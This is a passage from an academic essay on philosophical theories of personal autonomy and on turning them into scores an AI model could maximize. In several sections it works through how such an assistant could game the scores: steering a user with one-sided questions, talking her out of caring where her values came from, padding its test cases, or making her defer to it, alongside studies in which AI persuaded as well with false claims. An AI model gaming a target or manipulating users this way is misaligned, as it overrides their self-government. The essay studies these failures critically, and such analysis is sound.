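Her overall score is the average of H(d) over the desires she acts on. Christman's 2009 conditions cover only a person's basic organizing values and commitments, so a designer who followed them would leave out her taste in tea. The assistant then could not raise the average by giving her dozens of harmless wishes, as it could with a score based on endorsement.

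An assistant with this target could ask a user how she came to want something and tell her about influences she hasn't noticed. A young woman choosing a degree might like to know, for example, that parents are more likely to expect their sons than their daughters to go into science and engineering, as Walsh reports. The assistant should be open about its own influence too. If it suggested the degree and she later says she has always wanted to study it, the assistant should remind her of the suggestion. It could also teach her the skills that Meyers describes, so that she can examine her desires without its help.

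The account then depends on what "undistorted" excludes. Some exclusions are easy, such as reflection by someone who is drugged, exhausted or under threat, or who has been given a false account of her past. Christman also excludes self-deception and accepts that some people may need therapy before they can reflect on their motives at all.

Conditioning is harder to deal with when it is so strong that the victim still identifies with the desire after she learns where it came from, a case Christman imagines in a note on a similar account by Robert Young. If her reflection can still count as "undistorted", desires instilled by a thorough enough brainwasher pass the test. If it can't, the designer has to recognize the conditioning without relying on the victim's verdict, even though every upbringing conditions people to some extent.

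The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) raises the related worry that oppression may taint a person's judgments about herself as much as her desires. If those judgments then need their own test, the regress that troubled Frankfurt begins again.

An assistant can't observe the imagined reflection, so it has to estimate the result, and Quante shows two ways of doing this. It can predict how this particular person would respond, given the mind her history has left her with. The result is then hers, but it includes any distortion her history produced. Or it can use general assumptions about what human beings need and what it is rational to want. These may correct the distortion, but the result is no longer based on her own biography.

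In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) find the same difficulty in attempts to correct people's preferences for use in economics and AI. What counts as "full information", or as a circumstance that makes a choice unreliable, depends on outside judgments about human flourishing and authenticity. They propose building such judgments into the way AI systems represent values, so that the systems can distinguish changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation.

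Christman argues that outside standards would cut autonomy off from the decisions and judgments of real people. He adds that for any process a theorist condemns, one can imagine somebody who autonomously wants her choices to form in that way. This is a good reason to keep the person's own verdict in the definition of autonomy, but it gives a designer no way to tell a sound verdict from one that conditioning has fixed in advance.

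### An evening's conversation

Examining where a desire came from can lower a person's approval of it, so pursuing this target can reduce endorsement. The woman in the earlier example acts on ten motives in a month and approves of six. Two of those six lead her to keep the accounts of her brother's shop without pay and to avoid arguments at work. When an assistant asks her where these two came from, she remembers that her parents praised her brother for answering back and praised her for being useful, and she stops approving of either motive. The share of motives that she endorses, E, drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Even if she then stops acting on the two motives, E rises only to 4/8, or 0.5.

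H moves in the other direction. Suppose her chance of accepting a motive after examining it is 0.2 for the accounts and for avoiding arguments, 0.9 for the other four she approves of, and 0.1 for smoking, checking her phone in bed and making snide remarks. It is 0.9 for Sunday rest, because she would accept it once she saw that only her parents' opinion counted against it. The average is 0.52, and it rises to 0.6 when she stops acting on the first two motives.

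The conversation itself did not change H. The chance that she would accept those two motives on examination was already 0.2 before anyone asked her about them, and the average rose only when she stopped acting on them. The assistant could have had the same effect without mentioning her childhood, for instance by filling her evenings so that she had no time for the accounts. If a designer wants people to reflect, the score has to include a separate reward for reflection.

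It could do better still by persuading her that origins don't matter. It might say that nobody chooses her parents, and that a useful habit is no worse for having come from an unfair lesson. If she came to believe this, she might accept the two motives however she examined them. Their chances of being accepted would rise to 0.9 and the average to 0.66, above the 0.6 she reached by examining her motives and changing her life. The designer can't easily call this a distortion, because strict defenders of endorsement accounts seriously argue for the same view.

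A possible repair is to judge her desires by the standards she had before the assistant discussed the matter with her. That removes the assistant's incentive to loosen her standards, but it also excludes anything she learns from the assistant about how to judge her own past.

### Education programmes on genital cutting

People have tried to prompt this kind of reflection about female genital cutting, a much harder setting. The practice involves partly or totally removing the external genitals, or otherwise injuring them, for non-medical reasons. *Eradicating Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Williams-Breault, 2018) classifies it as violence against women and girls, and cites estimates that more than 200 million girls and women were living with its effects and about 3.6 million more were at risk each year.

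Meyers doesn't assume that every woman who goes along with the practice lacks autonomy. Some women conclude that tradition, or marrying and having children, matters more to them than bodily integrity. She thinks people agree far too little about such values to say that these women never choose autonomously. But she also warns fellow content-neutral theorists that a person whose attitudes fit together smoothly may still need to examine them rigorously and change them drastically.

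She looks to education programmes that strengthen women's ability to reflect. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to take their own experience seriously. Another invited them to imagine the suffering of women who had become infected and the grief of families whose daughters had died. A third had them imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to other cultures. This third exercise addresses where a desire comes from, because a woman who has always believed her faith requires cutting can see that others of the same faith live without it.

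Meyers holds that these programmes succeed because they exercise participants' introspection and imagination, and that a woman who took part and still chose the practice could have gained autonomy. Williams-Breault lists education focused on empowerment among the ways to eradicate the practice, and by that standard the same woman's choice would count as a failure. An assistant that maximized H would agree with Meyers and accept either decision, as long as the woman would stand by it after examining its history. But the decision is often about a daughter, and the mother's score doesn't measure what happens to the girl.

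### Experiments with chatbots

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether talking with a chatbot changes what people value or do. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closest to prompted reflection. This preregistered study randomly assigned 200 adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a baseline group. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote a reply, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, the three chatbot groups first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot introduced as a thinking partner, while the baseline group read a fixed answer compiled from all three models' outputs.

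Everyone received AI-written material, so a difference between the groups reflects the conversation itself. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities toward what the study calls personal focus, roughly their own interests as opposed to other people's. A score that registered acceptance at the end of a chat could therefore record an effect that soon wears off.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One was a manager's promotion of a relative who had performed poorly. In each round, participants talked aloud with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the acts again. When they rated the same acts two weeks later, the changes had lasted. If five minutes can have such an effect, an assistant that asks a user where her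 values come from has to include its own earlier conversations with her among the possible answers.

Disclosing an AI's values may make people more careful about using it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) compared four groups who wrote with an AI's help. One group read a description of the AI's values before writing, another read it after completing a survey of their own values, a third saw the AI's values beside their own, and a baseline group saw no description. Describing the AI's values reduced people's reliance on it. This is encouraging for assistants that disclose their influence, but a person who relies less on an AI may fall back on what her upbringing taught her, without having examined either the AI's suggestions or her upbringing.

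None of this implies that chatbots easily change what people do at a cost to themselves. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 600 people online and kept 572 after exclusions. Those who made the decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give.

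People may well want an AI that helps them reflect. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) held workshops where 15 people trained an AI agent to make decisions about their own resuscitation and tested it on five scenarios. The agent's decisions matched theirs 86.7 per cent of the time, and some participants wanted it to draw out their values and prompt them to think. With so few people and no control group, the study cannot show whether such prompting works.

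These experiments measured reported values, reliance on an AI, donations and agreement with an agent. They bear on how AI affects judgment and behavior, but they don't establish whether people accept their own commitments after learning how they acquired them, which is what H is about. To test that, researchers could ask each participant to name an important commitment, then randomly assign participants to examine its origin with an AI, examine it with another person, or discuss an unrelated subject. A month later, they would ask whether participants still accepted the commitment and whether they thought the conversation had pushed them. Half of the AI conversations should use questions sympathetic to the commitment and half should use skeptical ones. If the two halves gave different answers, the results would reflect how the questions were framed rather than the commitments themselves.

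### Leading questions

The reflective assistant asks the Deferential Wife how she came to rank her husband's preferences above her own and what she would want for a daughter. Each question is fair, but together they push her toward the job, because they prompt her to examine where her deference came from but not where her competing desires came from.

One way to check the assistant's questions for bias is to imagine that she had asked for help accepting the offer instead. If the assistant would not then have asked comparable questions, such as where she learned that paid work matters or whether she would want a daughter to put a salary before a marriage, its questions favor one answer, even though it never states an opinion. The second education programme had the same slant. It invited women to feel for those whom the practice had injured, and a balanced version would also have asked them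 to imagine a mother whose uncut daughter cannot find a husband.

Balance has a drawback in that case, because organizers who believe the practice is violence have good reason not to argue both sides. But their reason is that the practice is wrong, which is different from wanting women to govern themselves, the only reason an assistant that maximizes H has. Because H rises when a person drops a desire she would reject, the assistant gains by choosing questions that lead her to drop the desires that score lowest on its estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the questions may make it true.

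### Benson's student

Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life. But she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and body. She has absorbed the idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. Benson objects that these norms are so deeply ingrained that she probably didn't resist them as they took hold, and wouldn't have resisted even if she had been aware of what was happening. Under Christman's test, her desire to have the right look therefore counts as her own.

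Her unhappiness doesn't change the result, because Christman's later test concerns alienation from the norm, and what she dislikes is her own appearance. Benson argues more generally, in his chapter for Veltman and Piper, that people who have internalized oppression usually don't interpret their hurts and limitations as signs of subordination, so an honest report of their experience can conceal their subordination.

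The student scores close to 1. An assistant could tell her how the fashion industry profits from her doubts, and she might agree, find it interesting, and ask for help choosing a conditioner. The assistant would then have no reason to raise the subject again.

Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the kind of oppression in such examples prevents people from reflecting altogether. The student may well be able to reflect, since she is clever and has time to think. But Benson's objection is that reflection would probably leave the norm in place, so it applies even if she can reflect.

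Walsh offers a better reply, using another student, one who chooses her college subject freely and would still welcome the choice in light of her history. Walsh proposes checking people's competence and reflection before and after a choice as well as when they make it, and cites an OECD finding that boys and girls who are equally good at mathematics and science have markedly different attitudes toward learning them. If the student gave up on mathematics at twelve while doing as well as the boys beside her, the trouble began long before she chose a subject. An assistant could look for the point at which she stopped seeing something as an option and let her try it, perhaps through a few weeks of interesting problems, before asking her what she wants. This works less well for beauty norms, because the first student may never have given up anything that she could now try again.

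### When to stop asking

A designer might decide that hypothetical reflection is too easy to game and reward actual reflection instead. The assistant would then be rewarded for every question that prompts reflection, and it might ask a father who has got up at night to comfort his baby where his wish to do so came from. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers a parallel worry about political theories that require citizens to know themselves and endorse their values on reflection. The worry is that most people don't meet this requirement, and that it conflicts with other ways people form commitments and obligations. Love and loyalty often grow without such reflection, and constantly reflecting on them may weaken them.

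Quante proposes instead that we presume people are autonomous and examine a particular case only when there is good reason for doubt. An assistant could follow this rule by asking how a user came to want something when she says she doesn't know why she keeps doing it, or when a relative is pressing her to decide by Friday. Otherwise it would help with what she asked. But the rule gives the assistant nothing to maximize, since its score wouldn't rise when it was right not to ask. The rule also depends on a list of reasons for doubt, and Quante denies that anyone could be certain such a list was complete.

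An assistant that asks questions or withholds answers also slows people down, and designers may mistake the delay for autonomy. *Autonomy Is Not Friction* (2026), a preprint, responds to a study that looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with an AI. It argues that autonomy develops over time and in relationships, so a measurement at one moment can't distinguish growing dependence from support that helps someone recover her bearings. A man who asks an assistant for reassurance every night after a bereavement looks dependent each night, even if he no longer needs it by spring. The preprint predicts that such errors will fall hardest on neurodivergent people and people affected by trauma.

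The criticism applies to H as well. A user annoyed by a refusal to answer may think for herself or just look elsewhere, and in neither case has she examined where her desire came from. But a company that appeals to the long run needs to state in advance when a user's reliance should have fallen, and by how much. Otherwise it can describe any degree of dependence as a stage on the way to independence.

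## Responsiveness to reasons

Benson's student can trace her concern with her looks to its source and keep it anyway. In his early work, Benson argues that her upbringing has left her unable to appreciate the reasons against the norm she lives by, however long she reflects. Reasons-responsive accounts treat this inability as a failure of self-government.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two rationales for such accounts. One is that when people do something very badly, they hardly do it at all, so someone who constantly misses what she has reason to do hardly governs herself. The other concerns whether people have authorized their own actions. Suppose a woman who wants to get out of debt signs for a new loan because she has misread the terms. She meant to authorize something that would reduce her debt, but the loan increases it, so in a sense she never authorized what she did.

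In the notes to their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund suggest that these accounts may owe some of their appeal to a confusion between governing oneself and controlling how one's life turns out. A man who gambles away his savings knowing the risks loses most of his future options, but the decision to gamble may be entirely his own.

### Recognizing a reason and acting on it

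John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza worked out the idea in detail as an account of moral responsibility, which for them concerns when people are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and respect. Buss and Westlund think Fischer and Ravizza's presentation also implies that a person who fails the test doesn't govern herself.

The test applies to the mechanism that actually produces an action, such as ordinary deliberation or stimulation by a surgeon's electrode in the brain. Fischer and Ravizza hold this mechanism fixed and imagine other situations in which the person has a sufficient reason to act differently, meaning one strong enough to settle the matter. They then ask whether she would recognize the reason and whether she would act on it.

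Recognition, which they call receptivity, has to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person would recognize must form a pattern an outside observer could understand. Some of these reasons must be moral, and the pattern must have at least a minimal basis in reality. Suppose a woman would refuse to pay £100 for a theatre ticket because it costs too much, but would pay £200 for the same seat. She recognizes a reason in the first case, but no observer could work out what she thinks money is worth.

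Fischer and Ravizza require much less of reactivity, the capacity to act on reasons. It is enough that in some possible situation the same process would lead the person to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. They hold that a process that can respond to one such reason can respond to any. Weak-willed people are therefore still responsible. Someone who knows she should visit her aunt in hospital but stays at home with a novel can't excuse herself by pointing out that she seldom does what she knows she should.

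Mele challenged the low bar with the case of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving home that he has stayed indoors for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. If his house had caught fire that day, he would have gone out, because he fears fire even more, and he would have gone on to the wedding. Fred would act on a reason to leave in that situation, so he passes the test. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this result. Fred's fear is strong but resistible, and they want to distinguish him from a man with an irresistible urge or a man whose brain someone else controls. They add that a person can be responsible without being to blame, and that they would not blame Fred.

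This answer suits a theory of responsibility, which has to settle who is open to praise and blame at all, but it is less convincing as an account of self-government. Fred may see every reason to go out, yet in ten years he has not managed to act on one. An assistant that aimed only to get people over Fischer and Ravizza's threshold would not help him, because he already meets it.

Fischer and Ravizza's last condition is ownership. A person makes the process her own by taking responsibility for it. She does this by seeing herself as an agent and accepting that others may fairly resent or thank her for what she does. Mele objects with the case of Phil, a philosopher who becomes convinced that nobody is truly responsible for anything but still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza reply that Phil isn't responsible, because he doesn't see his behavior as an exercise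 of freedom. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. If this condition were part of an AI's target, an assistant might, oddly, lower a curious user's score by explaining Phil's arguments well.

An optimizer needs some condition on how people come to have their capacities. Michael Bratman imagines a neurosurgeon who operates on him without his consent and leaves him with desires that fit together and respond strongly to reasons. Bratman thinks the surgeon has done wrong but may still have produced a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza believe that history matters. They start with two people who are equally out of control after drinking, only one of whom is responsible, because of how each came to be drunk. They argue that if history matters when the capacity to respond to reasons is missing, it would be odd if it didn't matter when the capacity is present. If a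 designer sided with Bratman and scored only present capacities, the surgeon's method would be an acceptable way to raise the score.

### The dictator's son

Susan Wolf's best-known example is JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. He grows up at his father's side, admires him, and later sends people to prison or to be tortured on a whim. JoJo wholeheartedly approves of his motives, so he passes both Frankfurt's and Watson's tests. Wolf denies that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that his actions are wrong. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, a responsible person must be able to revise her values in the light of "the True and the Good", though Wolf doesn't think of values as things that people detect with a special faculty.

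Like Fischer and Ravizza, Wolf is writing about responsibility. Benson applied a similar idea, which he called normative competence, to free agency. A competent person understands the standards that apply to her conduct and can criticize her options by them. Benson later replaced this view with one that requires a sense of one's own worth.

Knutzen (2020) directly defends the idea as an account of autonomy in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*. In one of his arguments, a woman who smokes without knowing the health risk is less autonomous in doing so than one who knows the risk and smokes anyway. A third woman knows the risk but has no idea what is good for her or what reasons this gives her. Knutzen thinks she is as blind as the first, so an account that requires knowledge of the facts should also require some grasp of values.

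Suzy Killmister rejects the comparison, holding that false beliefs about facts tend to damage autonomy but false values do not. One could defend her position by saying that people usually have their own reasons to want their factual errors corrected, because their aims depend on the facts. The first smoker wants to live long and is mistaken about how to do so. Correcting JoJo's values would serve none of his aims, so the correction would have to come entirely from outside him.

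Knutzen also asks why other people should let someone make a choice that will hurt her. He imagines a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. A settled outlook of her own would give others some reason to let her, but an understanding of what is at stake and why it matters would give them a much better one. He says people who approve of their choices but can't appreciate the reasons bearing on them are "a bit like blindfolded dart throwers". He grants that endorsement and historical accounts can explain a different kind of respect. If an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would refuse a blood transfusion, others have a reason not to give her one simply because the conviction behind the refusal is her own.

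*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen 2020) builds a whole theory on the ability to respond to reasons and treats whether a person's attitudes are truly her own as secondary. Mele's objection to Wolf gives a reason not to go that far. In his example, a man deliberately trains himself out of all moral sensitivity, and brainwashers then restore it against his will. He can now appreciate good reasons, but it is hard to believe that his new conduct is self-governed.

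### Twenty situations

To turn responsiveness into a score, let N be a number of test situations, each containing a sufficient reason for the person to act otherwise than she is inclined to. Her receptivity r is the share of these reasons that she recognizes, and her reactivity a is the share of recognized reasons that she acts on:

r = recognized / N,  a = acted on / recognized,  R = r × a = acted on / N.

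Suppose a woman faces 20 situations, recognizes the relevant reason in 12 and acts on it in 6. Then r, the share of reasons she recognizes, is 0.6, and a, the share of those she acts on, is 0.5. Their product, R, is 0.3. Facts and practice in reasoning should raise r, while treatment for a compulsion should raise a. The gains in this table are invented to show how r and a combine.

| Help from the assistant | Recognizes | Acts on | r | a | R |
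|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Facts and practice | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Treatment for a compulsion | 12 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Both | 16 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Because R is a product of two factors, improving one raises R more when the other is high. If Fred recognizes all 20 reasons to go out but acts only on the one that involves a fire, his R is 0.05. Giving him more facts about weddings would not raise it, but treatment that let him act on ten of the reasons would raise it to 0.5. Since facts take seconds to supply and a phobia may take months to treat, the assistant would again leave the hardest case until last.

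Scoring only *a* or only *r* would be worse. If only *a* counted, the assistant could hide the six reasons that the woman recognizes but doesn't act on, and she would then be acting on six out of six. If only *r* counted, the assistant could keep telling Fred what he was missing and never help him reach the front door.

R also doesn't measure which reasons a person misses. Two women who each recognize 12 reasons out of 20 get the same score, even if one misses eight scattered across her life and the other misses exactly the eight that concern her own interests. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an understandable pattern would not exclude the second woman, because not counting her own interests is an easily understood pattern. The Deferential Wife may be like the second woman. To address this, a designer could sort the situations by subject and score each person on her worst subject.

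The designer should also fix the list of situations before the assistant starts interacting with the user. If the assistant chose them, it could raise R by adding easy ones, just as it could raise E with thirty trivial motives.

### Whose reasons count

The score counts a situation only if it contains a sufficient reason, so it depends on what makes a reason sufficient. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's reasons come from her own desires and interests or hold independently of them. Fischer and Ravizza try to avoid the question, but a designer who uses the score has to answer it.

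If all the Deferential Wife's reasons come from what she wants and cares about, the assistant's role is to inform her. She has a reason to take the job only if it serves something that matters to her, and what matters most to her is her husband. The assistant might point out that he worries about money, that her salary would pay off the mortgage in six years, and that he has said more than once that he would like to retire early. She may not have put these facts together, and they could change her mind without any challenge to her values. If he cares more about staying where they are, the facts will support her refusal.

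This version resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls responsiveness to reasoning, a view held by Christman and Mele. On this view, a person governs herself if she can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them. She can do this while holding many false beliefs about what she has reason to do, and JoJo could do it very well. The view still depends on one outside standard, because reasoning has rules and a person can be wrong about whether she is following them. An assistant could point out that she has contradicted herself without having an opinion about how she should live.

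Now suppose that some reasons hold whatever she wants. Wolf and Knutzen need reasons of this kind, since JoJo's own desires would never count against his cruelty. The assistant must then decide what people have reason to do. Suppose its list of reasons includes the job offer as a sufficient reason to move, because a capable adult should have an income and work of her own. If the Deferential Wife considers the offer and declines, then by this list she has failed either to see the reason or to act on it, and the assistant does better on its target if she changes her mind. The same is true of every user who disagrees with the list, so the target comes close to steering people toward the choices the designer thinks right.

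Some philosophers would welcome that result. In *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, O'Shea responds to critics who want to replace the ideal of self-government with one of good government, which they call orthonomy. They see autonomy as an arbitrary kind of psychological harmony and care only about whether people's motives and deliberations respond to reasons. O'Shea replies that autonomy itself depends on such responsiveness. This defends autonomy against the charge of arbitrariness but gives a designer little help, because an assistant built to maximize responsiveness to the right reasons would do many of the same things as one built for orthonomy.

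### Competence and correctness

Benson replies to this worry that normative competence does not require being right. A person can understand the standards that apply to her and still judge badly or act against her judgment. She must be able to see what counts against her choice, but she need not choose well. Knutzen adds that if paternalism is wrong partly because it violates people's autonomy, then people must be able to make bad choices autonomously.

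To score competence in this sense, the assistant has to distinguish people who see a reason and reject it from people who can't see it. The woman in the example recognizes six reasons that she doesn't act on. She might say that in four cases something else mattered more to her, and that in the other two she knew better and gave in. All six count as failures under R. A competence score would count only the last two as failures, so she would succeed in 10 of the 12 cases and her total would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 without any change in her behavior.

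The same approach works less well for the eight reasons she misses. The assistant could ask her for the best case against what she is doing and give her credit if she can state it, but JoJo could probably recite that torture hurts. Wolf and Benson require a person to appreciate a reason, which means feeling its force, and the main sign of this is that the reason sometimes changes what she does. The more weight a designer gives to that sign, the more the competence score measures whether she chooses correctly.

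Knutzen's own position adds to the difficulty. Following T. H. Green, he distinguishes the ability to respond to reasons from the excellence of actually responding to them. He thinks other people must respect the ability, even in someone who wastes it, but suspects that they have most reason to promote the excellence. A goal is something to promote, so an assistant that followed this division would push its users to choose well and treat their right to choose badly as a limit on how hard it may push.

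Christman worries that views like this imply a sliding scale, on which less competent people have less protection from interference. Knutzen replies that everyone above a fairly low threshold can have the same right against interference, however far above it they are and however they use their ability. This is a good answer for coercion, such as by laws or locked doors, but an assistant seldom forces anyone to do anything. It chooses which facts to mention first and how often to return to a subject, and a right against interference may not cover those choices.

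### When circumstances change

People also make reasonable choices and then fail to notice when the reasons for them change. Bernard Berofsky, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, draws on psychology and psychiatry for the idea that some states of mind undermine autonomy because new information and experience can't affect them. Richard Arneson makes responsiveness to unexpected evidence a condition of autonomy.

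Suppose a woman takes a two-year post abroad because her father is in good health and her brother lives near him. After six months her brother moves away, and her father's letters become confused. Each month she reviews her decision, considering only the reasons she started with, and confirms it. She approves of her motives and would accept their history, so she does well on both E and H, but her reviews don't take account of what has changed.

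The condition should cover only evidence that a person could get and had not already allowed for. Someone who tells his friends to ignore him if he begs for a cigarette doesn't have to reconsider when he starts begging. No one can take in all the evidence, so the standard has to be one that ordinary people can meet.

An assistant could be very useful here without deciding what anyone ought to value. When the woman accepts the post, it could ask what she is relying on and write down that her father is well and that her brother visits every Sunday. When her brother mentions his new address, the assistant would remind her that she was relying on his visits. It only has to compare the news with her own list. If it does this reliably for years, though, she may stop watching for such changes herself.

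### Following a better-informed adviser

In "Outsourcing Self-Government" (2010), Mikhail Valdman considers a much more extensive form of delegation, in which a person hands the running of her life to experts who make decisions in line with her own values. He argues that she need not lose anything valuable for its own sake.

Such a person's responsiveness score depends on whether the designer scores her alone or together with the assistant. Suppose an assistant recognizes the reason in 18 of the 20 situations and the woman always follows its advice. She now does the right thing in 18 cases instead of 6, so R is 0.9 if the two are scored as one process. But if the assistant had given the opposite advice in every case, she would have followed that too and been right only twice, so the assistant is responding to the reasons and she is only following its advice.

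Deference to a person would give the same result. The Deferential Wife is already in the habit of deferring, so the assistant could raise her score quickly by getting her to defer to it instead of to her husband. Her choices would be better by the assistant's list, but she would still be living under someone else's direction, which is what Garnett found wrong with her life.

Measuring R without the assistant present would remove that incentive and reward teaching instead. But it would also discourage sensible reliance. A patient can reasonably take the pills her doctor prescribes without being able to explain the chemistry. Her trust is reasonable because it responds to reasons of its own. The doctor is qualified and has been right before, and the patient would ask for a second opinion if the pills made her worse.

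For a better score, the designer could test that trust by including situations in which the adviser is wrong and counting how often the user notices. A user who follows good advice and questions six out of ten bad suggestions is using the adviser well, but one who follows all advice, good or bad, has a high R only as long as the adviser deserves that trust.

### Changed minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives strong grounds for doubting that we can measure receptivity by whether people change their minds when they hear arguments. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

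In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders shifted opinion 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Their advantage was 4.6 points over 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points over professional canvassers.

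In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

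The most important finding for R is that the truth of the claims seemed to matter little. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of inaccurate claims (correlation coefficient r = 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

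People who respond to reasons should be persuaded more by sound arguments than by unsound ones, and these participants seem to have responded largely to quantity. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign true and false claims at random, and the 89 and 75 per cent come from averages over only 13 groups. Also, few people can check a statistic mid-chat, so a plausible false claim looks to them just like a good reason, and someone who believes it may be reasoning well from bad information. Even so, Knutzen argues that ignorance threatens autonomy whether it comes from deception or accident, and a rule against increasing users' factual errors would forbid the false claims in any case.

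Most of the change had faded when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their positions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The original changes may still have been reasonable, since people forget good arguments too, but the fading means that a receptivity score, like an acceptance score, shouldn't be taken at the end of a chat.

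Persuasion can also raise reactivity, the other half of the score. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which is a way of giving people reasons. An assistant could use the same skill to get a user to act on a reason she already recognized. Her reactivity would go up whether the assistant had strengthened her will or pressed her harder than she could resist. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

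A more direct test of receptivity would give each person sound and unsound arguments of the same length and fluency, on both sides of several questions, and compare how far each kind shifts her views. Suppose one woman shifts by 10 points after sound arguments and 9 after unsound ones, while another shifts by 5 and 1. The first changes her mind more, but the second is the better judge of arguments, because the difference is 4 points for her and only 1 for the first. Fact-checkers could decide which arguments about taxes or vaccines rest on false claims, but arguments about whether a wife should put her husband first would need a different kind of judge.

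## Accounts that limit what can be chosen autonomously

Some philosophers think that whether a wife governs herself depends partly on whether she is right to put her husband first. Sonya Charles, for example, defends a strong substantive account, on which no amount of reflection makes a preference for subservience autonomous. Weak substantive accounts don't rule out any preference, but they require an autonomous person to think well enough of herself.

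### Why reflection might not be enough

Natalie Stoljar gives the best-known argument for limiting the content of autonomous preferences. She starts from what she calls the feminist intuition, which Benson discusses in his chapter for Veltman and Piper. This is the belief that a woman isn't autonomous when her preferences come from "oppressive and misguided norms" that she absorbed while learning to be feminine. Such a woman may endorse the norms, accept how she came by them and reason well from them, so she can pass every test that considers only how she formed her preferences. Stoljar concludes that the fault must lie in the norms, and that only a theory that limits content can explain the intuition.

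Benson's example of a student who ties her worth to her looks fits this argument well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes a false stereotype to be natural and bases her desires and plans on it.

The argument depends on the intuition being right. Benson once held a view much like Stoljar's, but now thinks some women have strong reasons to accept a stereotypical norm and that their decisions can still be their own.

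Philosophers who limit what can be chosen autonomously disagree about what is wrong with the preferences they exclude. On the encyclopedia's reading, Hill's Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake because she fails to treat herself as her husband's equal. A woman who turns down a job to nurse her sick husband, knowing that her career matters as much as his, doesn't make this mistake, so the test doesn't exclude her sacrifice.

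Susan Babbitt appeals to a person's objective interests instead. She imagines giving the wife the sound reasoning about means and ends, full information, and vivid sense of the consequences that the political philosopher John Rawls gives his ideal reasoner. Babbitt thinks the wife would still choose deference, because being inferior to men is part of who she has become. She would need a conversion in her sense of herself before she could choose what is in her interests. An assistant that accepted this would expect giving her facts and practice in reasoning to fail, and would aim to change what kind of person she is.

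### Sour grapes

The debate about content overlaps with one about adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are poor or their circumstances oppressive. Jon Elster's model is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. The fox has turned against the grapes, without noticing, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he can't have, and not because he learned anything new about them.

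Other philosophers use the term for preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Ann Cudd calls desires "deformed" when oppression leads people to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. Anita Superson holds that such desires can't be a person's own.

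Adapting to bad circumstances doesn't always mean losing autonomy, though. In his chapter for Veltman and Piper, Christman compares two runners who can no longer run after accidents. Abby changes her values and comes to see herself in new ways, such as a teacher with disabilities. Bernice still wants her old life and gets into her wheelchair each day with bitterness. Christman thinks Abby keeps her autonomy and Bernice loses much of hers. But he also describes Irina, whom others have forced into sex work and who keeps some autonomy by not adapting. She refuses to see herself as a prostitute and thinks of herself as a survivor.

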